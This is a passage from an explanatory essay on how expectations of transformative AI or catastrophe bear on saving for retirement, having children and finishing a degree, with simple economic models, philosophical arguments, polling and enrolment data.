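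Mowshowitz has a more basic doubt about whether anyone would honour human property at all. He sees no reason why AIs far more capable than people would leave humans in charge of all the capital. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague, who compares such ownership to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. If Mowshowitz is right, shares would be useless even to people who survived.

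Private savings therefore matter most in a fairly specific future, in which owners keep most of the gains, governments hand out little, and courts still protect small shareholders. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* is often cited for the broader claim in its title, but according to a note added later, many readers misunderstood it. Its main concern is that societies will have less reason to care about people whose labour they no longer need, and its definition of "capital" includes factories and data centres as well as money.

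### A race to save before AI arrives

In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) models how much people would save if they all believed that wealth would determine who gets the automated labour.

Identical households earn wages, own capital and decide each year how much to spend. They know that transformative AI could arrive in any year, with probabilities that Maresca based on forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus. When it arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and AI replaces all human labour. The total amount of labour stays the same, but the income from it now goes to whoever controls the AI. A household's share depends on how much capital it owns at that moment:

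share of AI labour = (k / K)^λ / average of (k / K)^λ over all households

Here k is the household's capital, K is the average household's, and λ measures how strongly wealth affects a household's share of AI labour. If λ = 0, every household gets the same share. If λ = 1, a household that is 10% richer than another gets 10% more AI labour, and if λ = 4, it gets 46% more.

Each dollar of capital now does two things for its owner. It earns the usual return, and it also improves the household's position if AI comes next year. The second benefit is worth

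p · (λ / k) · V

where p is the chance that AI arrives next year, and V is the value to the household of all the labour income that would follow. V is very large, so even a small p is a strong reason to save.

With λ = 1, households start out saving around 80% of what the economy produces. With λ = 0, they run down their savings for the first 5 to 12 years, because they expect to be much richer soon and want to spend some of that wealth now. The growth forecast is the same in both cases, so the difference in saving in this model comes entirely from how the gains are divided. Musk's advice roughly fits λ = 0, and the case for saving more fits λ = 1 or above.

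Interest rates rise too. Only capital that people own counts towards their share of AI labour, so they want a lot of interest before they will lend money instead of buying more capital. The one-year rate starts at 9.85% with Cotra's forecast and 16.34% with Metaculus's, compared with about 3% when λ = 0. Making wealth count for even more, with λ = 4, raises the Metaculus figure only to 18.51%.

This saving doesn't give any household a larger share, because they are identical and all save the same amount. They would all be better off if they could agree to save less.

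Maresca admits that the saving rates are extreme and thinks that obstacles such as borrowing limits would moderate them in practice, so 80% is a poor target. The model also leaves out catastrophe, which would reduce the reward for saving. And it assumes that every household believes the same forecast, although Maresca thinks most real households probably expect the economy to go on as it is. If so, someone who saves for AI while their neighbours don't would get ahead of them, so saving isn't futile for the few people who start early.

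### AI shares as insurance

Shares in AI companies look like natural insurance for someone who fears losing their wages to AI, because the shares should pay more if wages fall. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) quantifies this idea. AI agents wrote most of the paper from an outline by Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board. Chen warns in the preface that one proposition, about when households would want to block AI development, is wrong as written. The part about share prices is better founded because it adapts a 2012 model of how innovation displaces existing workers and firms.

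In the main example, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50%, but the typical household's share of it halves, so that household consumes 25% less than before. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%. Their dividends become 3.2 times as large, while other companies' dividends grow by 20%.

This insurance is expensive if other investors have noticed the same danger. If they see a 1% chance of such a leap each year and no risk of extinction, AI shares cost 26.5 times their annual dividends and other shares cost 13.3 times, so a person who buys AI shares pays about twice as much for each dollar of current dividends. If the leap has a 20% chance of causing extinction, AI shares cost only 1.7 times as much as the others, because the insurance is worthless if everyone dies.

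Chen says the insurance is incomplete mainly because ordinary investors can't buy much of what will replace them. Founders and early investors hold many of the most valuable stakes, and some of the companies that will matter don't exist yet. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Small investors get some exposure through listed companies that own parts of private ones, but they miss much of the early growth.

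Most people also can't afford enough AI shares to replace the income they could lose. For example, a worker whose income fell from $60,000 to $45,000 would lose $15,000 a year. At the prices in Chen's example, $50,000 of AI shares would pay about $1,900 a year beforehand and $6,000 afterwards. The extra $4,100 would replace a little over a quarter of the lost income. Replacing all of it would take about $180,000 of shares, which few workers worried about their jobs have.

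AI shares could also do badly in a future where the saver needs the money. Schrager describes one in which the data centres don't pay off, and the stock market falls and takes years to recover. A broad index fund already includes the large listed AI companies and would lose less in that case, though it would also gain less from a leap in AI.

### Does buying AI shares speed up AI?

A person who thinks AI is dangerous may not want to finance it, but a small purchase of shares in a large listed company has almost no effect on the company's finances. Someone who spends $20,000 on shares in a $3 trillion company pays the previous shareholder, not the company itself, and ends up with less than a hundred-millionth of the company. The company benefits only if the purchase pushes up the share price, which would make it cheaper to raise money or pay staff in shares. A purchase this small hardly moves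 the price, and any slight rise encourages other investors to sell.

If millions of households tried to insure themselves in this way, AI companies would find it easier to raise money, though each household would be responsible for only a tiny part of that, in proportion to its purchases. Maresca takes the arrival date of AI as given in his model, but he points out that it probably depends partly on private investment in research, which people's expectations could influence.

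The reply is much weaker for new shares. When a company sells shares in a private funding round or an initial public offering, it gets the money and can spend it on computers and researchers. Trammell and Patel's advice to get into private AI firms is therefore open to the objection. But those shares would also do the most to complete the insurance in Chen's model.

Even if buying AI shares does no harm, it gives the buyer a reason to hope that AI companies do well. This matters little for most people, but a lot for a regulator or safety researcher whose job may require them to slow those companies down. Some people will also refuse to profit from something they think could kill everyone, whatever effect their purchase has. They lose little by refusing if they are nearly certain of catastrophe, because the shares would help them only if they survived.

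### One saver and four futures

Suppose a saver thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe before retirement, a 20% chance of abundance, a 20% chance of a capital-dominated future and a 40% chance of an ordinary one. They can extend the two-period model to all four futures to work out what share of their income to save.

In the ordinary future, they will get a state pension worth 20% of their working income, as before. In the capital-dominated future, they will get only 10%, because the government has lost most of its tax revenue from wages and does little to tax owners. Savings keep their value in both. An extra dollar is worth nothing to them after a catastrophe, and nothing in the abundance future either, so those two futures drop out of the equation. With income set to 1, the best amount to save, a, satisfies

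(1 − a)^(−g) = b · [O · (a + 0.2)^(−g) + C · (a + 0.1)^(−g)]

where O is the probability of the ordinary future and C that of the capital-dominated one. The table uses b = 0.5, as before, and shows what happens when the saver moves 20 percentage points from one future to another.

| Catastrophe | Abundance | Capital-dominated | Ordinary | Share to save, g = 1 | Share to save, g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
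| 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 11% | 25% |
| 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 11% | 25% |
| 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 5% | 21% |
| 40% | 20% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 17% |
| 20% | 0% | 20% | 60% | 17% | 28% |
| 20% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 18% | 30% |

Someone certain of an ordinary future would save 20% of their income with g = 1 and 30% with g = 2. The saver in the first row should still save, but less than that.

A saver's pension decision depends on the combined probability that Soares is right about catastrophe or Musk is right about abundance, not on how that probability is split between them.

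The best saving rate depends most on the probability of the capital-dominated future. If the saver shifts all 20 percentage points of probability from that future to catastrophe, the best rate falls from 25% to 17% with g = 2, and from 11% to zero with g = 1. If the 20 points come from the ordinary future instead, it falls only to 21% and 5%. The saver would be poorer in the capital-dominated future, so each dollar would matter more there.

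This result depends on how governments treat people who own little. If the state paid everyone half their former income in the capital-dominated future, the saver in the first row would need to save only 4% with g = 1 or 19% with g = 2. If nobody honoured property claims, that future would count as another catastrophe for the purpose of saving, and the fourth row would give the answers.

Better returns can mean saving more or less, depending on g. If the saver's investments tripled in value in the capital-dominated future, the saver should put away 14% instead of 11% with g = 1, because each dollar saved would do more good. With g = 2, the saver should put away 22% instead of 25%, because a smaller amount would already keep them out of poverty.

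The calculation probably understates how much a young person should save, because it assumes that wages last until retirement. If wages collapse when someone is forty, that person has had fewer years to save and needs the money to last decades longer.

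## Should someone who expects catastrophe have children?

Expecting catastrophe before old age can justify stopping pension contributions, because the money would never be used. It is not automatically a reason to stay childless, since a child who dies young has still had a childhood.

People who discuss this on internet forums tend to treat several worries as one, though a good answer to one often doesn't resolve the others. A short life might wrong the child, or the child's death might be painful. The parents might not be able to live with that expectation. Raising children takes time away from work on AI risk, and the children may grow up to find no paid work. Perhaps a couple should wait until the outlook is clearer.

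### Can a life worth living wrong the person who lives it?

In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise recalls that a friend's parents asked their priest in the 1980s whether it was all right to have a child when there might be a nuclear war. The priest said yes, and Wise agrees. She thinks it is better to have a reasonably happy life cut short than never to be born. Most children seem to her to be having a pretty good time by about age one, so even another five or ten years would be very worthwhile for her own children. Mowshowitz likewise writes in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* that he "would much rather exist for a bit than never exist at all".

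Wise also mentions that her older children said they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. That is weak evidence, because hardly anyone who is enjoying life wishes they had never been born, and children can often tell what their parents hope to hear.

Suppose a child's life contains more good than bad from the child's own point of view, but AI ends it at the age of ten. The philosophical question is whether the parents wronged the child by creating it.

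Dying at ten is terrible compared with living to eighty, but the parents didn't take seventy years away from the child, because they had no way to give that child a longer life. If they had stayed childless, the child would not exist, and if they had waited, they would have had a different child, from a different egg and sperm. Derek Parfit named this the *non-identity problem* in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It is hard to explain how an act can wrong someone if it leaves them no worse off and they would never have existed without it.

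Some philosophers reply that you can wrong a person without making them worse off overall. In a 1999 article on "wrongful life", Seana Shiffrin imagines a rich man who drops gold bars from a plane onto an island because he has no other way to share his wealth with the people there. One bar breaks a man's arm. He keeps the gold and is better off on balance, but Shiffrin thinks the donor still owes him an apology and perhaps compensation. In her view, you may break an unconscious person's arm to save them from a worse harm, such as burning in a car, but not just to make them richer. Parents are more like the donor, since nobody needs rescuing from not existing. A high chance of dying at ten adds to the burdens the child never agreed to.

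Shiffrin's argument is hard to use here because it applies to all parents. Every child will face illness and grief, and will eventually die. Shiffrin concludes that having children is never morally innocent, though not that it is always wrong. Someone who thinks having children is fine in ordinary times, but uses this argument against having them when catastrophe is expected, has to explain why the prospect of a child dying at ten makes it wrong if the prospect of dying at eighty does not.

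Historians estimate that for most of human history, close to half of all children died before adulthood. If parents owe a child a fair chance of growing up, then most of the parents who have ever lived were wrong to have children. One could excuse them because they couldn't offer any child better odds, but the same is true of a couple who expect an AI catastrophe.

David Benatar thinks that creating someone always harms them, however long and happy their life. His argument in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) depends on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure:

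- Pain is bad, and pleasure is good.
- The absence of pain is good, even if nobody exists to enjoy it.
- The absence of pleasure is not bad, unless somebody exists who is missing out on it.

Benatar argues that never existing has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage. A person who exists has some pain, which is bad, and some pleasure, which is good. If the same person never exists, the absence of pain is good, but the absence of pleasure is not bad. In support, he points out that we feel sorry for people who suffer in a distant country, but not for the happy people who might have lived on an empty island.

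Elizabeth Harman replied in 2009 that Benatar uses "good" in two ways. If he means good *for someone*, the absence of pain can't be good for a person who never exists. If he means that the world is better without the pain, then the world is also worse without the pleasure. Either way, the asymmetry between pain and pleasure disappears. Benatar answers that the absence of pain is good when judged by the interests of the person who would otherwise have existed. But by the same standard the absence of that person's pleasure looks bad, so he needs a further reason to treat the two differently.

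Whether or not Benatar is right, his argument can't help someone who would happily have had children in a world without AI. It rules out having children in that world too, so anyone who accepts it can decide without a forecast about AI.

Wise's argument is the stronger one for a child who will probably live at least several years. It is weaker for a baby, and she says she isn't sure about babies. If a couple expect catastrophe within about two years, pregnancy would take up much of that time, and the child would have little time to enjoy anything.

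### What if the end is worse than death?

Wise assumes the worst case is death. She admits she hasn't properly thought through the possibility of dystopia or torture, and says anyone undecided about having children should think about those outcomes more than she has.

The usual answer on forums is that a hostile AI would probably kill everyone quickly. This may be right, but it is a guess, because nobody has observed such a scenario. Growiec and Prettner's scenarios include extinction long after an AI takeover, which would leave people living under the AI's control for years. Soares, Hubinger and Hinton gave probabilities of extinction, which don't indicate how much people would suffer first.

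It doesn't take a large probability of a terrible life to matter, if the life would be bad enough. Count a good life as +1 and a terrible one as −m. If the child's chance of a terrible life is q, then creating the child is good on average as long as

q < 1 / (1 + m)

If a terrible life is 9 times as bad as a good life is good, the highest acceptable chance of a terrible life is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%. Two people who agree about the chance of extinction could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how bad a life can get.

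Many philosophers also believe that the misery a person would suffer is a reason not to create them, while the happiness they would enjoy is no reason to create them. Taken strictly, this means no chance of a good life can make up for any chance of a terrible one. Every child has some chance of a terrible life, for example because of disease, so the strict view rules out having children. A milder version lets a possible child's happiness offset the same child's suffering, which leads back to the formula.

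This seems a stronger reason to hesitate than a short life does. But its strength depends on q, and people who worry about AI have argued far more about whether it will kill everyone than about whether it would make them suffer first.

### Could the parents bear it?

One forum commenter said that having children has almost no downside, because in a utopia the children do well, and if AI kills everyone it makes no difference whether a couple had any. Another pointed out that it might matter to the child, and that a parent who expects to lose a child will feel much more anguish in the meantime.

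Shammas (2026) reported on that anguish for CNN on 28 September in *Parents confront a new fear*. Molly Kinder had left her job as a researcher at the Brookings Institution to start an organisation focused on AI and jobs. One September morning in Washington, she was walking home after dropping her children at school when she read on social media that people in the AI industry were warning of human extinction. She stopped a block from the school. Kinder knew the subject professionally, but she told CNN that she reacted as a mother and felt truly afraid of something outside her control for the first time.

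A mother from North Carolina went to Washington with Pause AI US, a group that wants to stop the development of the most advanced AI. She held up a photo of her 16-year-old daughter in meetings with congressional staff and ended every meeting in tears, according to CNN. Liz Black, a writer who lives near Philadelphia, had worried about climate change before deciding to have her son, now three and a half. Her mother had written, about her own decision to have children, that life was worth repeating, and this helped Black decide. AI, which she wasn't thinking about then, is now a constant background worry, but she tries to concentrate on her son.

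Even people who are glad to be parents can struggle with fear for their children's future. In a reply to Wise's essay, the father of a three-month-old girl wrote that he wanted a good world for her but felt unable to ensure it, and that this weighed on him more heavily than he had expected.

Mowshowitz thinks children help with despair, because they give their parents hope and something to protect. A mother on another forum, who was expecting her second child when she wrote, had assumed that a child wouldn't be worth having if the world ended within a few years. A month after her first was born, she suddenly felt that having the child would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day. But she and Mowshowitz are describing their own experience of parenthood, and someone who already finds the forecast hard to live with might feel differently.

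This worry is about the parents' own lives, not about wronging the child, so they can largely decide how much it counts. Timing also matters more for the parents. The first years of parenthood are often the most exhausting, and some people put up with them because they look forward to what comes later. One commenter had worked for about four years at the institute Soares now runs and was about to have a child himself. He still thought a large chance of disaster within two years was a pretty solid reason not to spend those years on pregnancy and a baby.

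### Time away from the problem

Some people who work on AI safety are reluctant to have children because of the time it would take. One forum commenter said they had not had a second child because their timeline had shortened. Their estimate of the chance of advanced AI by 2040 had risen from 30% to more than 70%, and their timeline later shortened further. They thought much depended on whether a person was working to reduce the risk and whether a child would interfere with that work, and they thought both were true of them.

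The working time a parent loses to raising a child matters more if timelines are short. Suppose a child takes up a fifth of a parent's working time for five years, or one full year of work. A parent with a forty-year career ahead loses 2.5% of it. If the parent thinks that only the next five years can affect how AI turns out, that year is 20% of the work they think matters.

Mowshowitz would still tell nearly everyone to have children. He thinks people can do only a limited amount of creative work in a day, and that children teach their parents things that help them think about AI. He would reconsider for the very few people he considers uniquely placed to help, but he tells his readers that they are not among them.

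Wise is more willing to admit that having children can hurt people's work. She mostly doesn't believe the theories that parenthood makes people more productive, especially for mothers. She thinks people are entitled to make a big personal decision as they like, even if their work suffers, and equally entitled to care more about the work. She objects to a norm that treats giving up children as a sign of dedication, which she thinks would harm a field. One compromise is to spend a lot of money on childcare. Wise also directs readers to an exchange between Anna Salamon and Oliver Habryka, two longtime members of the rationalist community, about whether people who care about existential risk should have children.

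The 20% in the example is a share of one person's work, so the loss to the world depends on how much that person would have achieved. For most people, even a whole career would change the risk very little. The argument is therefore weak for most people who fear AI, although a few researchers could reasonably accept it.

### A child who may never have a job

In late 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested on Twitter that the last person who would ever be employable at intellectual work might have been born in 2016 or 2020. If so, a child born now will never be able to earn a living from intellectual work.

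Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "my kids will never be smarter than AI," but he isn't worried. He expects them to grow up far more capable than his own generation and very good at using AI (Fortune, 2025). His company sells AI, and being good at using it doesn't guarantee anyone a wage if it can do the job alone.

Wise compares today's parents to parents in 1750 who trained their children as blacksmiths or shoemakers when factories were coming. But she adds that stopping then would have been a mistake, because factories took a long time to replace those trades. A friend of hers thinks it is good for children not to build their self-image too much around a career.

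A commenter on another forum compared the problem to having a child with an intellectual disability. Parents already accept that a child might never be able to do intellectual work, and those who would love the child anyway have no new reason to hesitate. The comparison addresses the worry that the child's life would lack value, but not the worry about how the child would eat, which depends on who gets what the machines produce. The second worry is most serious for parents who own little and expect little help from the state.

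### What would a couple learn by waiting?

Waiting is a possible compromise for a couple who can't decide, but it lowers their chance of having a child because fertility declines with age. In 2004 the French demographer Henri Leridon used a simulation model to estimate a woman's chance of conceiving naturally within four years and having a live birth. His estimates were 91% if she started trying at 30, 84% at 35 and 64% at 40. The other figures in the table are straight-line estimates between his.

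| Woman's age now | Chance if she starts now | Chance if she starts in three years | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 91% | about 87% | 4 points |
| 35 | 84% | about 72% | 12 points |
| 37 | about 76% | 64% | 12 points |

Because the decline gets steeper with age, the real loss is probably a little smaller than this at 35 and a little larger at 37. Leridon estimated that fertility treatment would make up for about half of the births lost by waiting from 30 to 35, and less than 30% of those lost by waiting from 35 to 40. Eggs frozen at a younger age would help more, though they don't guarantee a birth. Waiting also leaves less time for a second child.

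The benefit of waiting depends on how much a couple learns. By late 2029, they will know whether AI beat top experts at nearly everything before 2028, as the AI Futures Project thought it might well do. If such AI has arrived and nothing terrible has happened, they can relax somewhat. If it hasn't arrived, the danger may only have been delayed.

Suppose the woman is 35 and the couple, like the undecided person in the earlier example, think the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 90% or 10% per decade. They therefore put their risk for the next decade at 50%, and their chance of getting through the next three years at 74%. If they do get through, the probability they give the 90% view falls from 50% to 34%, which still leaves them far from certain, and their estimate of the risk for the following decade falls to 37%.

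Whether that is worth the wait depends on how they feel about a child whose life catastrophe cuts short. Count a child as +1 if there is no catastrophe in the child's first ten years, and as −x if there is. If we ignore the time it takes to conceive, the average values are

start now: 0.84 × (0.50 − 0.50x)

wait three years: 0.74 × 0.72 × (0.63 − 0.37x)

The couple should wait if x is above about 0.4, for example if they think a child's early death would be half as bad as a long life would be good (x = 0.5). Wise thinks a short life is still good, which makes x negative, so on that view they should start now. If x is above about 1.7, they shouldn't have a child even after three quiet years.

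By contrast, a couple who are sure that the risk is 50% every decade would learn nothing from three years without a catastrophe. At 38 they would face the same 50% risk over the next decade, with a lower chance of conceiving, so they would do better to either start now or decide against children. Waiting works best for people who expect the danger to pass soon. If the couple believe that the whole 50% risk falls in the next three years, with none after that, waiting is better whenever x is above about 0.14.

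"Wait and see" is reasonable advice for people who are unsure which forecast to believe, or who expect the next few years to settle the matter, provided the possibility of their child dying young troubles them enough to justify a delay. It is poor advice for a woman in her late thirties who has already made up her mind about the forecasts.

### Is fear of AI reducing births?

David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who has warned about AI for years, told CNN that he doesn't have children partly because of what could happen if people lose control of it. Kinder, Black and the mother from North Carolina already had children when they became frightened, so their stories aren't evidence that such fear reduces births. The Institute for Family Studies describes a worry that AI could erase humanity by making people choose not to have children, but that is a prediction rather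 than a finding.

CNN cites polling from around the start of September in which 64% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become powerful enough to seriously threaten humanity's survival. Two days after CNN's report, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about such a threat. The increase in concern seems to have come from liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

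The numbers are much lower when pollsters ask whether extinction is likely. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). If most people who expect extinction don't rank AI among their political priorities, probably few of them are giving up children because of it.

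Research on other fears gives some idea of how much fear of an AI catastrophe could affect decisions about having children. For the 2025 report *The Real Fertility Crisis*, the UN Population Fund and YouGov surveyed more than 14,000 adults in 14 countries. About one in five said that fears about the future, such as climate change, war and pandemics, had led or would lead them to have fewer children than they wanted. About twice as many, 39%, cited financial limitations. People could give several reasons, and some were predicting what they would do later, so the survey doesn't show that these fears reduced births by a fifth.

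Climate change is the closest comparison, since it also makes people ask whether it is fair to bring a child into the world. Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries in 2021, and 39% said that climate change made them hesitant to have children, though many were years away from having to decide. Matthew Schneider-Mayerson and Kit Ling Leong (2020) surveyed 607 Americans aged 27 to 45 who already took climate change into account when thinking about having children. Of these, 96.5% were very or extremely concerned about how their existing or possible children would fare in a changed climate, but that percentage doesn't apply to Americans in general.

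A 2023 review by Hope Dillarstone and colleagues covered 13 studies with 10,788 participants. In 12 of them, people who were more concerned about climate change wanted fewer children or felt less positive about having any. These findings describe attitudes and plans, and people often have more or fewer children than they planned because they don't find a partner, can't conceive or change their minds.

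Ben Lockwood, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald looked at births instead, in *Are Environmental Concerns Deterring People from Having Children?* Using a British survey that interviews the same people year after year, they found that people with a greener lifestyle were less likely to go on to have a child. This is better evidence than a statement of intent, because the researchers could see who later became a parent. But the difference may not come from fear for a child's future. Some environmentalists have fewer children to reduce their emissions, and environmentalists may differ from their neighbours in other ways that affect family size. Someone who fears AI has no motive like reducing emissions, because having a baby doesn't make AI more dangerous. Climate worry could therefore reduce births more than an equally strong fear of AI would.

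## Is a degree still worth finishing?

A student deciding whether to finish a degree can't wait as long as a 22-year-old deciding whether to have children, because each extra year of university takes money and time. Students who have dropped out because of AI feared that they might die before graduating, or that employers would soon have no use for what they were learning.

### Students who left

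Alice Blair started at MIT in 2023 and left without a degree. "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI," she told Forbes in August 2025, as quoted in Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*. She thought a large majority of scenarios end in human extinction. She had also hoped to meet people at MIT who wanted to make AI safe, and apparently didn't find enough of them. She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, and had no plans to return to MIT. In March 2026 she was writing the *ML Safety Newsletter*. A four-year degree begun in 2023 would end in 2027, so it is too early to say whether she would have lived to graduate.

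Joshua Clymer, a second-year student of mathematics and computer science at Columbia, took a gap year in autumn 2022, and by the following May he doubted that he would go back, Marketplace reported. He thought AI would very probably replace most jobs within two decades, and after seeing GPT-4 he told a former classmate to forget about a career in computer science. He also feared human extinction, and wanted to work on AI safety while he could still help and the job still existed. He admitted that he might be wrong.

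Clymer also went to the Center for AI Safety, where he shared an office with a computer science student who had left Stanford because AI was advancing so fast. He later studied catastrophic risks at METR (METR, *Josh Clymer*). MATS's *Joshua Clymer* lists him as a researcher at Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. He was still writing for Redwood's blog in November 2025, when it published *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025), which describes one reason alignment could be hard.

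Blair and Clymer did well, at least professionally, but both found work in the field they cared about without a degree. A student without such an offer is in a very different position. Magazines are also less likely to feature students who left and then struggled.

Nikola Jurković, a Harvard alumnus who had been active in the university's AI safety club, told Forbes that if AI is about to automate your career, "every year spent in college is one year subtracted from your short career." He thought AGI was perhaps four years away and full automation of the economy five or six. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, told Forbes that AGI within five years was extremely unlikely.

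### Is there a wave of dropouts?

In October 2025, Gallup and the Lumina Foundation surveyed 3,801 American students, and the results came out the following April. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* reports that 14% had thought "a great deal" about changing their field of study because of AI, and another 33% had thought about it "a fair amount".

In Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, 16% of students said they had changed their field because of AI. The share was 13% among students working towards a bachelor's degree and 19% among those on shorter associate degrees. It was 21% among men and 12% among women. The figures rely on students' own explanations of their choices and come from an opt-in online panel, so the true shares could be somewhat different.

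A quarter of students in technology subjects told Gallup they had switched subjects because of AI. If Gallup sorted students by what they study now, some of them had switched into technology. Among all students, 12% said that worry about AI's effect on jobs was an important reason for enrolling.

Gallup's *The State of Higher Education 2026* (2026) found that a third of enrolled students had considered withdrawing in the previous six months, but their main reasons were stress and mental health, followed by cost. The poll covered only enrolled students, so it can't measure how many people have left.

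Enrolment records are a better test, and they show no sign of a wave of dropouts. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Black and Hispanic College Freshmen Return for Their Second Year* (2026) tracked the 2.62 million students who entered American colleges in autumn 2024. Higher Ed Dive reported that 77.1% were still at some college a year later, up from 76.8% for the previous year's entrants and the highest share in a decade.

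People are also still starting degrees. The number of undergraduates rose by 0.6% in autumn 2026, down from 2.4% growth the year before, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). The estimate is preliminary and uses data from only 46% of the institutions that report to the clearinghouse. Barshay's *Americans may have soured on college* (2026) makes the same point about earlier years, when Americans' opinion of college changed much more than their behaviour.

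Computer science is the exception. Undergraduate enrolment in the subject at four-year colleges fell by 12.4% in autumn 2026, while engineering and the health professions each grew by more than 6%, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Undergraduate enrollment inched up this fall, while master's dips 3.7%* (2026). Rembert's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* reports that the subject lost 18.4% of its undergraduates over two years. Some of them have probably gone into data science and data analytics, which had no official category of their own until 2020 and had nearly 80,000 students by autumn 2025, according to National Student Clearinghouse's *Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education*.

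A few more computer science students are leaving college altogether. Of those who started a bachelor's degree in the subject in 2024, 85.0% were still in college a year later, the lowest share among the ten largest fields. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026) notes that this was 1.3 percentage points lower than for students who started in 2022. Fear of extinction may have played no part in the drop, since recent computer science graduates had an unemployment rate of 7% in 2024, which is reason enough to reconsider the degree.

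A small number of people like Blair could easily go unnoticed in the records. If 1,000 of the 2.62 million new students had left because they expected AI to kill them, the share still in college would have fallen by 0.04 percentage points.

### What finishing is worth

Suppose a student has two years left and could earn $40,000 a year without the degree or $60,000 with it. Finishing costs $80,000 in lost wages and $20,000 in tuition, or $100,000 in total. The degree then brings an *earnings premium* of $20,000 a year for as long as graduates earn more than other people.

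Call the yearly premium W, the number of years it lasts T, and the annual hazard h. Adding up the premium over all T years, with year t weighted by the survival probability e^(−ht), gives

expected value = W · (1 − e^(−hT)) / h

At a 50% risk per decade (h = 6.9%), with an annual premium of W = $20,000 and a 40-year career, the premium is worth about $270,000 in total. That is far below the $800,000 the student would collect if nothing went wrong, but still much more than the $100,000 cost. If AI also eliminates the premium after four years, the total falls to about $70,000, and finishing loses money.

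| How long the premium lasts | No risk of catastrophe | 10% risk per decade | 50% risk per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $80,000 | $78,000 | $70,000 |
| 10 years | $200,000 | $190,000 | $140,000 |
| 20 years | $400,000 | $360,000 | $220,000 |
| 40 years | $800,000 | $650,000 | $270,000 |

In the top row, finishing loses money even for someone who sees no risk of catastrophe. In every other row it makes money, even at a 50% risk per decade. Over a 40-year career, the degree loses money only if the risk is above about 86% per decade. Automation therefore matters much more than extinction in this calculation, and Clymer's worry about jobs is a better financial reason for leaving than Blair's fear of dying.

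Clymer forecast that most jobs would disappear within two decades, but a degree's wage premium that lasted close to that long would easily pay for two more years of study. To justify not finishing his degree, he needed either his much bolder claim that computer science jobs in particular were about to disappear or the fact that he already had the job he wanted. Someone who can get the same work at the same pay without a degree gains no wage premium by finishing one.

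Jurković's argument works with his own dates. If wages stop in six years, a student can leave now and earn $40,000 a year for six years, or finish and earn $60,000 a year for the last four. Both come to $240,000, but leaving also saves $20,000 in tuition. Finishing therefore costs the student only $20,000 if Jurković is right, whereas leaving costs $700,000 if he is wrong and the degree's wage premium lasts for 40 years.

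A student who is unsure can weigh these cases by how likely each one is. At a 50% risk of catastrophe per decade, finishing pays on average unless the student is at least 85% sure that the premium will be gone within four years of graduation. The case for finishing is even stronger for someone with only a few months left. If finishing costs another $25,000, the premium has to last only about 16 months for finishing to pay off.

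The graduate wage premium can disappear in more than one way. AI could do everyone's work, or it could do office work but leave plumbers with plenty to do. In the second case, graduates would earn no more than other people, but wages in general would hold up. Only students who expect that second outcome have a reason to learn a trade instead.

The premium could also grow. In a forum reply to an undergraduate who worried that ChatGPT already coded better than they did, a doctoral student suggested that employers might rely more on degrees as AI improves, because tests of applicants' work will be less informative when everyone has AI help. Both this suggestion and the claim that the premium will vanish in four years are speculative. The doctoral student expected AI to be able to do their own PhD before long, but still advised almost anybody who wanted a high-impact career not to drop out without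 an excellent alternative.

### What the calculation leaves out

Interest and the delay before graduation change the numbers most. At 5% interest and a 50% risk per decade, a 40-year premium that starts in two years is worth about $131,000 today, and the cost, spread over those two years, is about $89,000. Finishing still pays, but by much less than in the simpler version. A four-year premium is worth about $50,000. With these figures, the student should leave if they think the chance of the premium disappearing within four years of graduation is above about 50%, down from 85%.

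The $20,000 is also only an example. Graduates earn more than other people partly because many of them would have earned more even without a degree, so the difference in average pay overstates what a degree adds. The difference also varies a lot by subject and university.

Finishing a degree has benefits besides a higher salary. A foreign student usually needs to stay enrolled to remain in the country, and may need the degree to qualify for a work visa afterwards. Friends and contacts from university can lead to jobs, although a student who has already met them keeps much of that benefit after leaving. Blair, who went to MIT partly for the people, had less reason to stay after finding too few of the right ones.

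The decision also depends on how much the student enjoys university. Someone who loves their subject could reasonably spend the last two years of their life studying it, while a student who hates university and expects to die soon has a good reason to leave that isn't counted in lifetime earnings. That reason is the best defence of Blair's choice. On financial grounds alone, even if all the danger came before graduation, leaving would have made sense only if she put her chance of dying by then above seven in eight.

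### People who learn that they will die young

Economists have some evidence on how people respond when they have fewer years to benefit from education. Huntington's disease is an inherited disorder that destroys nerve cells in the brain. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and people typically die 15 to 20 years later. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation.

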